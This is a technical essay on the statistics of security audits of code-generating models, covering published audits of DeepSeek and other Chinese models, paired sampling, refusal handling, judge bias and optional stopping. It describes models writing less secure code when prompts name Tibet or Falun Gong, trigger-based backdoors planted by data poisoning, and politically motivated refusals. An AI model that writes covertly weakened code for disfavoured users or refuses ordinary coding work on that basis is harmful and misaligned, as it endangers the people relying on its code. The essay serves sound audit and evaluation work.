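# Sequential and adaptive sampling in security audits of code-generating models

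## Sampling audits for vulnerabilities that depend on context

A language model that writes computer code can answer the same request safely one time and unsafely the next. A sampling audit measures how often the unsafe answers occur. The auditor sends the model a fixed set of coding tasks many times, grades every answer for security flaws and counts the unsafe ones. Some audits test specifically whether the model writes less secure code when the prompt mentions a client, place or group irrelevant to the task. There are many such mentions to test and each graded answer costs money, so the auditor has to limit how many answers to collect for each. In a sequential audit, the auditor looks at the results as they arrive and may stop early. In an adaptive audit, the auditor also uses the results so far to choose what to test next.

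Much of the recent work concerns Chinese models, partly because so many developers now use them. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported security shortcomings in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and attributed part of a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese AI to the company's products.

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, the billions of learned numbers that determine their output, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. No established method lets an auditor read from the weights how a model will treat a request from a bank in Tibet. The developer may not know either. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describe attacks in which a trigger pattern leads a code assistant to suggest subtly flawed code. An attacker can plant the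 association by poisoning the training data, without the model's creators knowing. With the weights, however, an auditor can run one fixed version of the model as often as the budget allows, without any filter that the company's own service might add.

### Draws, conditions and the baseline

A draw is one generated answer and its security grade, and an audit's budget is measured in draws. A condition is a context, such as a named place or client, added to the prompt to test its effect on code security. The baseline is the same set of coding tasks without added context. The vulnerability rate of a condition is the probability that a draw under it is graded vulnerable, and the uplift is that rate minus the baseline rate. If 19% of baseline draws and 27% of draws under a condition are vulnerable, the uplift is 8 percentage points.

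The baseline matters because vulnerable code is common. *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026), a vendor's regular test of many models, found a flaw from the OWASP Top 10 (a standard list of common web security risks) in roughly 44% of cases. An auditor who gets one flawed answer to a prompt that mentions Tibet has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the mention made a difference.

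A bare prompt is not always a sufficient comparison. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that small random changes to a prompt can affect the security of the code that open-weight models write. *The Language of Security* (2026) tests whether deleting a single grammatical part of a prompt has similar effects. So a gap in security between a prompt about Tibet and a bare prompt may come from the extra words, regardless of their content. The usual remedy is a neutral control, an added context of similar form that nobody expects to matter. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of how the surrounding code affects security, includes a placebo made of security code from an unrelated project.

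### Two published audits

In November 2025 the US security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, an audit of DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had released that January. The audit used 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, including database access and cryptography. The system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's request, told the model it was a code-generating assistant. The researchers extended that sentence with a phrase for the client ("for a financial institution"), a phrase for a place or group ("based in Tibet"), or both. They combined 121 configurations of these phrases with the 50 tasks to make 6,050 prompts and sent each prompt five times, for 30,250 draws per model and 250 per configuration.

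The list of phrases has 25 entries for the client and 9 for the place or group, counting "none" in each column, so it allows 225 pairings. CrowdStrike does not explain how it chose 121 of them.

Because 30,250 programs were too many to review by hand, a second language model acted as judge, scoring each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). One human annotator scored 85 randomly selected answers on the same scale. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy (about 77 of the 85 answers) and an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that were in fact vulnerable with the share of vulnerable answers that the judge flagged, and a perfect judge scores 1. The effect of the remaining errors on an estimated uplift depends on whether they fall equally on the condition and the baseline.

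DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases with no added context, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Out of 250 draws, 19% is 47 or 48 vulnerable answers and 27.2% is 68. CrowdStrike also reports that several modifiers, including mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, produced statistically significant deviations from the baseline, but it doesn't name the test or give a table of rates by configuration.

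The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, and an audit has to decide beforehand how to count these refusals. The model's written reasoning often contained a full plan for the task, but the final answer was a one-line refusal. Because CrowdStrike ran the raw weights with no outside filter, it concluded that the refusals come from the weights. *R1dacted* (2025), an academic study of censorship in R1, reports similar evidence from a related model. DeepSeek-V3, hosted on Microsoft's Azure, gave similar refusals and evasions to the study's 10,030 prompts, though much less often than R1.

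CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not deliberately train the model to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model toward one narrow behavior produces bad behavior in unrelated areas. Training for political conformity may have given certain names negative associations that then affected the code. The company presents this as a guess and says it lacks the information to assess the cause.

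Booz Allen Hamilton, a US government contractor, ran a broader and shallower audit in May 2026. Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026) covers four Chinese models and one American model in more than 2,800 trials. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* counts 3,389 test runs, built from eight coding tasks, 27 trigger conditions, two prompt languages and five user personas, with up to 15 repeats. The 27 include a bare prompt and four neutral controls, such as a local restaurant and a football fan club. The results differ a good deal between models:

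| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government user | Refusals on tasks sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (US) | −18% | 2% |

These are changes in an aggregate score, so they are not directly comparable with CrowdStrike's rates. Booz Allen saw no backdoors, says it has no proof of intent, and calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment. The appendix also makes a good case for repetition, because a test that runs each prompt once measures one sample from a distribution and gives little evidence of the model's usual behavior. The appendix describes such tests as the default in most corporate purchasing.

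By that standard, the audit's samples look small. Because of refusals, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its runs for vulnerabilities. If those were spread evenly over five models and 27 conditions, each combination would have seven or eight runs, compared with CrowdStrike's 250. The published changes have no margins of error. Booz Allen (2026) nevertheless says in its press release that three of the four Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro with its 5%, wrote "significantly more vulnerable code" for a US government user.

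A separate problem is that Booz Allen's American and neutral personas differ in security guidance as well as nationality. The American persona works for a defense contractor, and its text includes a promise of rigorous security review and the names of federal security standards. The neutral persona has no security guidance, so a difference in results could come from either factor. Booz Allen evidently saw the problem, since it added a plain federal-agency persona for the tasks in which a model audits existing code. The +130% for Qwen3-Coder comes from a cleaner comparison, between the bare prompt and one with a short phrase naming a US federal agency.

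### Criticism, and an attempt to repeat the result

A week after CrowdStrike published its report, Uren (2025) objected in the Lawfare article *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* that CrowdStrike might have picked out its most striking results. He pointed out that CrowdStrike gives a rate for an industrial control system in Tibet, but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in any other setting.

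The Washington Post had published part of the missing context two months earlier. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying the Post's story, gives a rate of 22.8% for an industrial control system with no group named and 42.1% for a request on behalf of Islamic State. It is unclear whether these numbers come from the same run as the November ones, although 22.8% is exactly 57 of 250. If they do, the control system accounts for 3.8 points of the headline uplift, a little under half, and the mention of Tibet adds 4.4. The effect for Islamic State is much larger, but 42.1% can't be a whole number of answers out of 250. Perhaps CrowdStrike had first removed the refusals, which were 61% for that group.

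No independent team appears to have reproduced either audit. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz reports trying to reproduce CrowdStrike's audit with Aditya Singh in MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. They varied the tasks and the judge's instructions, and tried far more extreme contexts than CrowdStrike's, including a company that promotes Falun Gong ideology and wants a monopoly over its Chinese competitors, but found no increase in vulnerable code.

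This failure is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding, because the baseline vulnerability rate in one of the main experiments was too high to leave much room for an increase. As the discussion under the post brought out, it was about 85%, compared with CrowdStrike's 19%. A commenter who read the answers initially suspected the grader was wrong, then agreed with it that the code was insecure. CrowdStrike's headline effect multiplies the odds of a vulnerable answer by about 1.6, which would raise 85% only to 90%. The pair counted scores of 3 and above as vulnerable, but CrowdStrike never published its cut-off, its tasks or its judge's instructions. gersonkroiz names these missing details, and the pair's lack of a security background, as possible reasons for the failure.

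Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Fox News that the prompts in Booz Allen's audit were unnatural, since a real government employee would hardly tell a coding assistant who they work for, and that the published evidence was insufficient to verify the causal claims. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible, though he thought deliberate triggers implausible and the difference probably small in practice. His answer to the complaint about unnatural prompts was that coding agents increasingly read whole codebases, where a license header can reveal who the client is without anyone typing it.

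It is not entirely clear how Booz Allen accessed the models it tested. Its report lists both cloud access and locally hosted copies, but a representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online. An online service may add filters or instructions, so the finding could reflect the service rather than the weights. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* also notes that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services, and Booz Allen argues in its report that the United States needs advanced capabilities for evaluating foreign models. This possible conflict of interest is a reason to want the data published, though it is not evidence against the numbers.

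### False alarms and missed effects

Uren's objection is statistical. The null hypothesis for a condition is that it does not raise the vulnerability rate above the baseline. For the control system in Tibet, this means that the difference between its 68 vulnerable answers and the baseline's 48 was due to chance. Suppose that both true rates were 23.2%, the average of the two observed rates, that the baseline also had 250 draws, and that all the draws were independent (repeated tasks make this only roughly true). The condition would then produce at least 20 more vulnerable answers than the baseline about one time in fifty.

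A false alarm is a flag on a condition that does not raise the vulnerability rate. Many auditors accept a 5% chance of one, so they flag a condition when luck alone would produce so large a gap less than 5% of the time. The Tibet condition would be flagged under this rule if it were the only one tested. But if one of CrowdStrike's 121 configurations was the bare prompt, each of the other 120 could show a large gap by luck. If none of the 120 raised the vulnerability rate (the global null), we would still expect two or three to show a gap this large.

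The one published configuration is not enough to tell whether CrowdStrike's finding is luck. Several configurations mention Tibet, and the company's claim about Tibet may pool them and rest on far more than 250 draws. How far to discount the largest of many results is a separate problem.

Power is the probability that the audit flags a condition that has an effect of a given size. If the true rate is 19% at baseline and 27.2% under the condition, an audit with 250 draws for each and a 5% false alarm rate has about 70% power, so about three in ten such audits would miss the effect. Raising the power to 90% takes around 450 draws for each.

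An auditor testing many conditions has to choose which kind of error to limit. The family-wise error rate is the probability of flagging at least one condition that has no effect. Testing 120 harmless conditions at 5% each produces six false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 99.8%. When all the tests use the same 250 baseline draws, false alarms tend to occur together, because an unluckily low baseline makes every condition look bad. The chance of at least one then falls to roughly 60%, which is still too high. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 120 and test each condition at about 1 in 2,400. This holds the family-wise error rate to 5%, but reduces the power to detect the Tibet effect from 70% to about 12%.

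The false discovery rate (FDR) is a less strict criterion than the family-wise error rate. It is the expected share of flagged conditions that have no effect. If an audit flags 20 conditions and 4 of them have no effect, the false share in that audit is 20%. The FDR is the average of this share over many hypothetical repetitions of the audit, counting the share as zero when an audit flags nothing. An FDR of 10% is often acceptable to an auditor who is listing conditions for closer study. The family-wise error rate is more natural to control when a public accusation rests on a single condition.

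### What an equal split leaves unused

CrowdStrike gave every configuration 250 draws, and *A.S.E 2.0* runs every condition three times per task. An equal split is useful because the auditor can fix it in advance, every condition gets about the same precision, and standard statistical tests apply at the end. Booz Allen instead repeated what it calls key tests up to 15 times, but doesn't say whether it picked them before or after seeing any results.

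An equal split's first weakness is that the auditor doesn't use early results to decide where to sample next. One pass of CrowdStrike's 50 tasks through all 121 configurations takes 6,050 draws, a fifth of the total. At a rate of 19%, a configuration should then have nine or ten vulnerable answers. Suppose one has 4 and another has 18. An equal split gives each 200 more draws, although the first is now a poor candidate and the second a good one. Bringing every configuration up to the 450 draws that 90% power requires would take 54,450 draws in total. Giving 200 extra draws to only the ten most suspicious would add 2,000 to the original 30,250.

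The second question is when to stop sampling a condition. If the true rate under some condition were 42.1%, the figure reported for Islamic State, 100 draws there and 100 at baseline would give about 97% power at the 5% level, and the remaining 150 would mostly confirm what the auditor already knew. If a condition falls just short of the threshold at 250 draws, a few hundred more might well show whether its rate differs from baseline, but an equal split doesn't allow for them.

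## What the audit tests: hypotheses, tasks and outcomes

An auditor can ask whether the model reacts to any of the contexts, which ones it reacts to, or whether a particular context raises the vulnerability rate by more than a tolerable amount. Each question has its own null hypothesis. Below, p(c) is the vulnerability rate under condition c, averaged over the audit's coding tasks, and p(0) is the baseline rate.

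| Question | Null hypothesis | Meaning of a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Does any condition raise the rate? | p(c) ≤ p(0) for every condition c | At least one condition raises it |
| Does condition c raise the rate? | p(c) ≤ p(0) | Condition c raises it |
| Does condition c exceed a tolerance δ? | p(c) − p(0) ≤ δ | The uplift under c is larger than δ |

All three are one-sided. CrowdStrike's null hypothesis, by contrast, was that there would be no effect on the quality or security of the code, so a phrase that made DeepSeek-R1's code safer would also have counted as evidence against the null.

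The first row is the global null. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studies a two-sided version of it for an auditor who watches many data streams at once. The paper distinguishes sparse alternatives, in which only a few streams deviate, from dense ones, in which many do. In the dense case, an auditor can reject the global null without being able to identify any one stream that deviates. Suppose that each of 120 conditions raises the rate from 19% to 21%, and that the auditor has 250 draws for each condition and 5,000 for the baseline. The uplift in any one condition is smaller than its standard error, the typical size of a chance error, but the average over all 120 conditions is more than three standard errors above the baseline. The auditor could say that added context makes this model's code less secure, but could not attribute the effect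 to any one condition, such as Tibet.

The tolerance matters because a large enough audit will detect even trivial differences. For the control system in Tibet, the estimated uplift is 8.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.8 points if the draws are independent, so the estimate is a little over two standard errors above zero. But if the auditor had set a tolerance of 5 points, they could not have rejected the null with the same data, since a true uplift of exactly 5 points would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. Developers face a similar choice when they update a model. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) treats it as a three-way decision about whether accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed the same within a stated tolerance.

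### A known baseline or paired draws

The simplest way to test a condition is to treat the baseline as a known number and test p(c) ≤ 0.19, but this is risky if the number comes from a small sample. With 250 draws, a baseline estimate of 19% has a 95% margin of about ±5 points. If the true baseline is 22%, every harmless condition has a rate 3 points above the tested value, and more draws under the condition only make a false finding more likely. With 5,000 baseline draws, the margin falls to about ±1 point, which may be good enough when the effects of interest are much larger.

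The alternative is to pair the draws. The auditor picks a task at random and generates one answer with the condition and one without. The difference D is 1 if only the answer under the condition is vulnerable, −1 if only the baseline answer is, and 0 if both get the same grade. The expected value of D is the uplift, so the null becomes

E[D | all earlier results] ≤ 0.

*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026) uses a null of this form to test whether AI models that read stock charts respond to the relevant details. Each pair of charts differs only in those details, and under the null the expected score of the next pair, given everything before it, equals that of a coin toss. Because the null conditions on earlier results, an auditor can bet on the differences and stop at any time.

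Pairing also reduces noise a lot when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the model writes vulnerable code 80% of the time on 10 of the 50 tasks and 3.75% of the time on the other 40, which averages to 19%. If the condition has no effect, the difference between two answers to the same task has a variance of about 0.12, compared with 0.31 for answers to two tasks picked separately. The auditor therefore needs only 40% as many pairs for the same precision when both answers are to the same task. In an example with 164 programming problems in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing cuts the standard error of a comparison from 6% to 4%, and averaging several answers per problem cuts it to 1 or 2%.

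CrowdStrike gave every configuration the same 50 tasks, so its data can be compared task by task. The rough estimate of 70% power for its design used only the totals, so the real power may have been higher.

*Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) shows how using different tasks makes a comparison harder to interpret. The study tested ten open-weight models on code containing comments that ask for something insecure. Between 77% and 92% of the completions were vulnerable, compared with 2% to 5% on a separate set of ordinary tasks. Munir and colleagues say that this gap combines the effect of the comment with that of the task, because the first set consisted of web request handlers that pass user input to a sensitive operation and the second mostly did not. Isolating the effect of the insecure instruction would require testing the models on the same code with and without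 it.

### Why the tasks must be random

An adaptive auditor can use earlier results to choose which condition to sample next, because each condition's null hypothesis concerns only that condition. Using earlier results to choose tasks within a condition is riskier, because p(c) is an average over tasks.

Take an audit with two tasks. The model writes vulnerable code 5% of the time on task A and 33% of the time on task B, with or without the condition, so the average is 19% in both cases. The auditor notices that B keeps failing and gives it 80% of the draws. The expected rate is now 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 33% = 27.4%. Against a known baseline of 19%, this looks just like the published Tibet effect, even though the condition does nothing. (CrowdStrike's result can't have come about this way, since it gave every task the same number of draws.)

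Paired draws solve this version of the problem, because the baseline answers move to task B as well, but not the version where the condition has different effects on different tasks. Suppose the condition raises the rate on task A from 5% to 25% and lowers it on task B from 33% to 13%. The average is still 19%, so the null p(c) ≤ p(0) is true. But if the auditor sends 80% of the pairs to task A, where the condition has been doing worse, the expected difference is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 12 points. With enough pairs, the test will almost certainly reject a true null.

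An auditor who wants to steer freely can change the null to one about every task:

p(c, t) ≤ p(0, t) for every task t,

where t stands for the task. If this is true, every paired difference has an expected value of at most zero, no matter how the auditor used earlier results to choose the task. In the example the null is false, because of task A, and the test is right to reject it. The price is a weaker claim. The auditor has shown that the condition makes the code less secure on at least one task, which may be alarming enough if the task is password storage, but has shown nothing about the average.

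The auditor can still make a claim about the average by choosing tasks at random with unequal but known probabilities and weighting the results to compensate. The weight is the task's share of the average divided by its probability of selection. In the example, task A has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and task B a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The expected weighted difference is 0.8 × 0.625 × 20 − 0.2 × 2.5 × 20 = 0, which equals the true average difference. Every task must have a probability above zero, and the auditor has to record the probabilities before the draw, so the method doesn't work for tasks picked by hand.

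Weighting can also increase the number of draws needed. In this example the weighted differences have about 1.7 times the variance of those under equal sampling, so the auditor would need about 1.7 times as many pairs. Steering the sampling towards failures helps to find a bad task but can be a poor way to measure an average. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with adaptively chosen test items, cites an argument that uniform sampling may be competitive.

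A milder form of the same problem arises when an auditor runs all 50 tasks in shuffled order and checks the results along the way. Towards the end of a pass, the auditor knows which tasks are left. If the condition does most harm on those tasks, the next difference has a positive expected value even when the average uplift is zero. The auditor can avoid this by treating each full pass as a single result, or by picking every task afresh from all 50. Wang similarly advises betting on whole blocks when the pairs within a block depend on each other, and warns that shuffling the pairs is no substitute.

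### How far 50 tasks generalize

All 250 draws per configuration count as separate observations if the auditor is making a claim only about CrowdStrike's 50 tasks. If the claim is about coding tasks in general, those 50 tasks are a sample, and five draws on one task give less information than one draw on each of five tasks. For example, if mentioning Tibet happens to affect one task strongly, all five draws on that task are likely to reflect that.

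Statisticians call such data clustered and measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of pairs per task. The intra-cluster correlation, or ICC, measures how alike the differences from a single task are, from 0 (no more alike than differences from separate tasks) to 1 (identical). With five pairs per task and an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so 250 pairs from 50 tasks give as much information as 139 independent pairs. With 50 pairs per task, 2,500 pairs give as much as 231. However many pairs the auditor draws from these 50 tasks, they will never give more information than 250 independent pairs. This limits sequential audits because the easiest way to continue one is to draw again on the same tasks.

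*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured design effects for nine comparisons between closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a large multi-subject benchmark, with subjects as clusters. The median was 1.88, but two comparisons had values of 6.7 and 31.5. CrowdStrike published no results by task, so nobody outside the company can calculate the design effect for its audit.

The best remedy is to use more tasks with fewer draws on each. In the analysis, the auditor can average the differences for each task and treat the 50 averages as the data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for the same reason, and cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. These corrections need a reasonable number of clusters. According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*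 (2026), the usual methods understate the uncertainty when there are few clusters, as in a benchmark with 2 to 10 sources. CrowdStrike's tasks come from ten security categories, so a claim that extends to other categories rests on ten clusters rather than 50.

A hand-picked list of tasks is not a random sample of what programmers ask for, and no formula can make it one. Munir and colleagues used 700 different scenarios with one completion each, so they had no repeated draws from the same scenario. But they say their intervals describe variation within their own scenarios and don't extend to new tasks, frameworks or languages.

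### Refusals

The formulas so far assume that every draw is either vulnerable or not. A refusal contains no code, and DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong. Suppose that out of 100 draws under such a condition, 45 are refusals, 15 are vulnerable and 40 are secure, while out of 100 baseline draws 19 are vulnerable and 81 are secure. The result depends entirely on how the auditor counts the refusals:

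| Treatment of refusals | Baseline | Condition | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as not vulnerable | 19% | 15% | −4 points |
| Leave out | 19% | 27.3% | +8.3 points |
| Count as failures | 19% | 60% | +41 points |

All three rows are legitimate measures. The top row gives the chance that a request results in vulnerable code, and the middle row gives the chance that code is vulnerable if the client receives any. The bottom row gives the chance that the client does not receive secure code, which mostly measures refusals. An auditor who picks the row after seeing the results has three chances to report a finding instead of one.

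Leaving refusals out can create an apparent uplift where there is none, even though it seems natural for a claim about code security. In the earlier example, tasks A and B had rates of 5% and 33%. If the condition changes neither rate but makes the model refuse task A nine times in ten, 50 draws on each task give the auditor about 5 answers to task A and 50 to task B. About 17 of these 55 answers are vulnerable, a rate of 30.5% against a baseline of 19%. The rate rises only because the easy task supplies far fewer of the answers, not because any answer has become less secure.

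Comparing answers within each task removes this error, since the rates on A and on B have not changed. The comparison can still be biased if the model refuses selectively within a task, for example in cases where it would otherwise have written safer code than usual. Keeping refusals in the denominator avoids that problem, and Munir and colleagues do this with a fixed denominator of 700. However, a high refusal rate can then hide a real decline in the security of the code that the model does write. I think the most defensible choice is to count refusals as not vulnerable in the main test, announce a within-task comparison of answered requests as a second test, and publish the refusal rate for every condition.

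Broken code raises the same difficulty, because a program that doesn't run can't be exploited, but few clients would call it secure. One of CrowdStrike's examples, written for a financial institution in Tibet, was not valid PHP.

### Grading errors that differ between conditions

A grader's sensitivity is the share of vulnerable answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of secure answers that it passes. The rate that the auditor observes is

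observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

If sensitivity and specificity are each the same under the condition and the baseline, errors shrink the measured uplift but cannot create one where none exists. For example, if both are 91%, a true uplift of 10 percentage points appears as 8.2.

Grader error is a serious problem when it is more frequent under the condition than at baseline. Suppose that 20 of every 100 answers are truly vulnerable in both cases, and that the grader always flags 18 of them. At baseline its specificity is 95%, so it also flags 4 of the 80 secure answers, for an observed rate of 22%. Under the condition its specificity falls to 85%, so it flags 12 secure answers and the observed rate is 30%. The audit shows an uplift of 8 points although the code is equally secure in both cases.

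A sound sequential test gives no protection here because it guards only against sampling variation, and the expected graded difference really is 8 points. The gap is about two standard errors after 250 pairs and about four after 1,000. The test will almost certainly reject eventually, and an allocation rule that favors suspicious conditions will make it reject sooner by assigning more samples to the condition the grader scores most harshly.

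Such a difference is plausible, because a name in the prompt often reappears in the code, in comments or in the title of a web page. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that superficial changes that don't affect correctness swayed every language-model judge tested, and larger models were not reliably more robust. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes judges' security verdicts as varying widely with prompt and context. The bias can also hide an effect, because self-affirming comments tend to make judges more lenient. In CrowdStrike's Tibet example, DeepSeek-R1's flawed code came with an assurance that it followed PayPal's best practices.

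CrowdStrike checked its judge against only 85 human-scored answers, fewer than one per configuration, which is too few to settle the matter. The sample may also not represent R1 well. An accuracy of 91% and an F1 score of 0.89 imply that the judge and the annotator agreed that 31 to 34 of the 85 answers, or at least 36%, were vulnerable. That share is well above R1's published rates, so the sample probably included answers from the other models CrowdStrike tested.

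If the auditor knows the grader's error rates, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct for them:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, correcting each condition with its own specificity gives the right rate, 20%, for both. An auditor who measured specificity only at baseline would calculate 29.4% under the condition, and the false uplift would grow from 8 points to 9.4. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same failure in real data when comparing two models on biology questions. One model was truly 4.8 points more accurate. One judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The same algebra applies when comparing prompts.

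A mention of Tibet doesn't bias static analysers, programs that search code for known dangerous patterns without running it, but they have other weaknesses. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, checked 1,080 answers from GPT-4o by hand and found 39% vulnerable. The analyser Semgrep flagged a similar share, 40%, but it caught only 54% of the vulnerable answers, and the rest of its flags were false alarms. These figures imply a specificity of about 68%. With these error rates, Semgrep would measure a true uplift of 8.2 points as less than 2. The choice of analyser can also change a comparison between models. In *PurpCode* (2025), CodeQL found nearly equal vulnerability rates for two models, 3.2% and 3.1%, while CodeGuru found 5.2% and 3.7%.

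An analyser's errors can also differ between conditions if the condition changes how the model writes. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) fed analyser warnings to models as they wrote code. On one benchmark, the share of working programs without warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. A separate grader, which they had checked against human labels, confirmed a significant security gain in only 2. This is an extreme case because the models were responding to the warnings themselves, but a context that only changed coding style could have a similar but smaller effect.

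Running real attacks against the code avoids much of this, as long as the auditor also tests whether the program works. In another benchmark that Lunghi and colleagues used, models often removed a network setting that the task required. The attacks could then no longer reach the server, so fewer succeeded, though the code was no more secure.

The auditor can easily check whether the judge reacts to names by inserting the name from the condition into the comments and page titles of baseline answers and grading them again. The security of the code has not changed, so any shift in the grades is grading error. This check misses errors caused by other changes in the code. To find those, the auditor needs human labels from both the condition and the baseline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 95% to 85%, the auditor needs about 140 hand-checked secure answers from the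 condition and as many from the baseline. That is too much checking for 120 conditions but feasible for the few that the audit flags.

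## How repeated looks at the data raise the false alarm rate

An auditor who repeats CrowdStrike's design could compare each condition with the baseline after each of the five passes through the tasks, and stop sampling a condition once the difference is significant. This is optional stopping, or using the results so far to decide whether to collect more. It requires fewer draws, but if the auditor applies the ordinary 5% threshold at every look, a harmless condition has about a 14% chance of a false alarm.

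### Why the ordinary threshold fails

The z-score is the observed difference divided by its standard error. If a condition has no effect, its z-score after a fixed number of draws lies outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time, so a two-sided 5% test flags any z-score beyond those limits. The false alarm rate is about 5% only if the auditor tests once.

Suppose a condition is harmless and the auditor takes five looks. The first look has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the z-score stays within the limits, the auditor runs another pass, so half of the draws in the new total are fresh. The z-score first crosses a limit at this second look in a further 3.3% of audits. The remaining looks add 2.4, 1.9 and 1.6 points, bringing the false alarm rate to 14.2%. The additions shrink because each total overlaps with the one before.

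Repeated looks raise the false alarm rate because the auditor stops when a result is significant but keeps sampling when it isn't. Later draws therefore can't correct a misleading run, and each additional look is another chance of a false alarm. Of every 14 false alarms produced this way, only 5 would still have been significant if the auditor had continued to 250 draws.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated how fast the false alarm rate grows with the number of looks. The rates below for up to 20 looks, and for the limit of infinitely many, come from the University of Washington's lecture notes *Interim Monitoring* (2023). Those for 100 and 1,000 looks come from *Sequential Analysis*, an online textbook chapter. The last column applies these rates to 120 conditions with no effect.

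| Equally spaced looks | False alarm rate per condition | Expected false alarms among 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 10 |
| 5 | 14.2% | 17 |
| 10 | 19.3% | 23 |
| 20 | 24.8% | 30 |
| 100 | 37.4% | 45 |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | 64 |
| No limit | 100% | 120 |

The expected numbers of false alarms hold even when all the conditions share one baseline. They assume a two-sided test, so about half of the false alarms would wrongly show that the condition made the code safer. A one-sided 5% test has a false alarm rate of about 13% after five looks, which gives about 16 false alarms, all wrongly showing that the condition made the code less safe. CrowdStrike's equal split suggests that it did not stop early in this way.

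Uneven spacing raises the false alarm rate further. In an example from the University of Washington notes, a researcher looks after 10 observations and again after 10,000. The two results share almost no data, so they are nearly independent and the error rate is close to 9.75%. The same reasoning explains the last row of the table. With no limit on sampling, the auditor can keep spacing looks so far apart that each has a nearly independent 5% chance of a false alarm, and eventually one occurs. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) shows that no constant significance requirement can work for a test of unlimited length. The false alarm rate approaches 100% very slowly, though, and an auditor with a fixed budget will never get close to it.

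Statisticians have warned since at least the 1940s that repeated looks at the data raise the false alarm rate, and Anscombe named the problem "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954, according to *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022). Yet in an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance. The paper also quotes the lead author of a disavowed study of "power posing", whose team had checked the effect as it added subjects in small groups. She wrote that at the time this "seemed like saving money", a motive shared by any auditor who pays for every draw.

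### Boundaries planned in advance

The auditor can keep the same number of looks and use a stricter threshold at each one. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit McPherson with making this idea accessible to doctors in a two-page note. His table showed that ten looks, each at a significance level of 1.07%, give an overall false alarm rate of 5%.

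Pocock's 1977 boundary likewise uses one threshold for every look. O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 boundary starts very high and falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the look number. The table gives both for five equally spaced looks and an overall two-sided error rate of 5%. The uplifts apply when the condition and the baseline have equal numbers of draws and the observed baseline rate is 19%.

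| Look | Draws per condition | Pocock z-score | Uplift needed | O'Brien-Fleming z-score | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2.413 | 22 points | 4.562 | 45 points |
| 2 | 100 | 2.413 | 15 points | 3.226 | 21 points |
| 3 | 150 | 2.413 | 12 points | 2.634 | 13 points |
| 4 | 200 | 2.413 | 10 points | 2.281 | 10 points |
| 5 | 250 | 2.413 | 9 points | 2.040 | 8 points |

At every look, O'Brien and Fleming's rule requires roughly 20 more vulnerable answers from the condition than from the baseline. That gap is almost impossible in the first 50 draws and feasible in 250.

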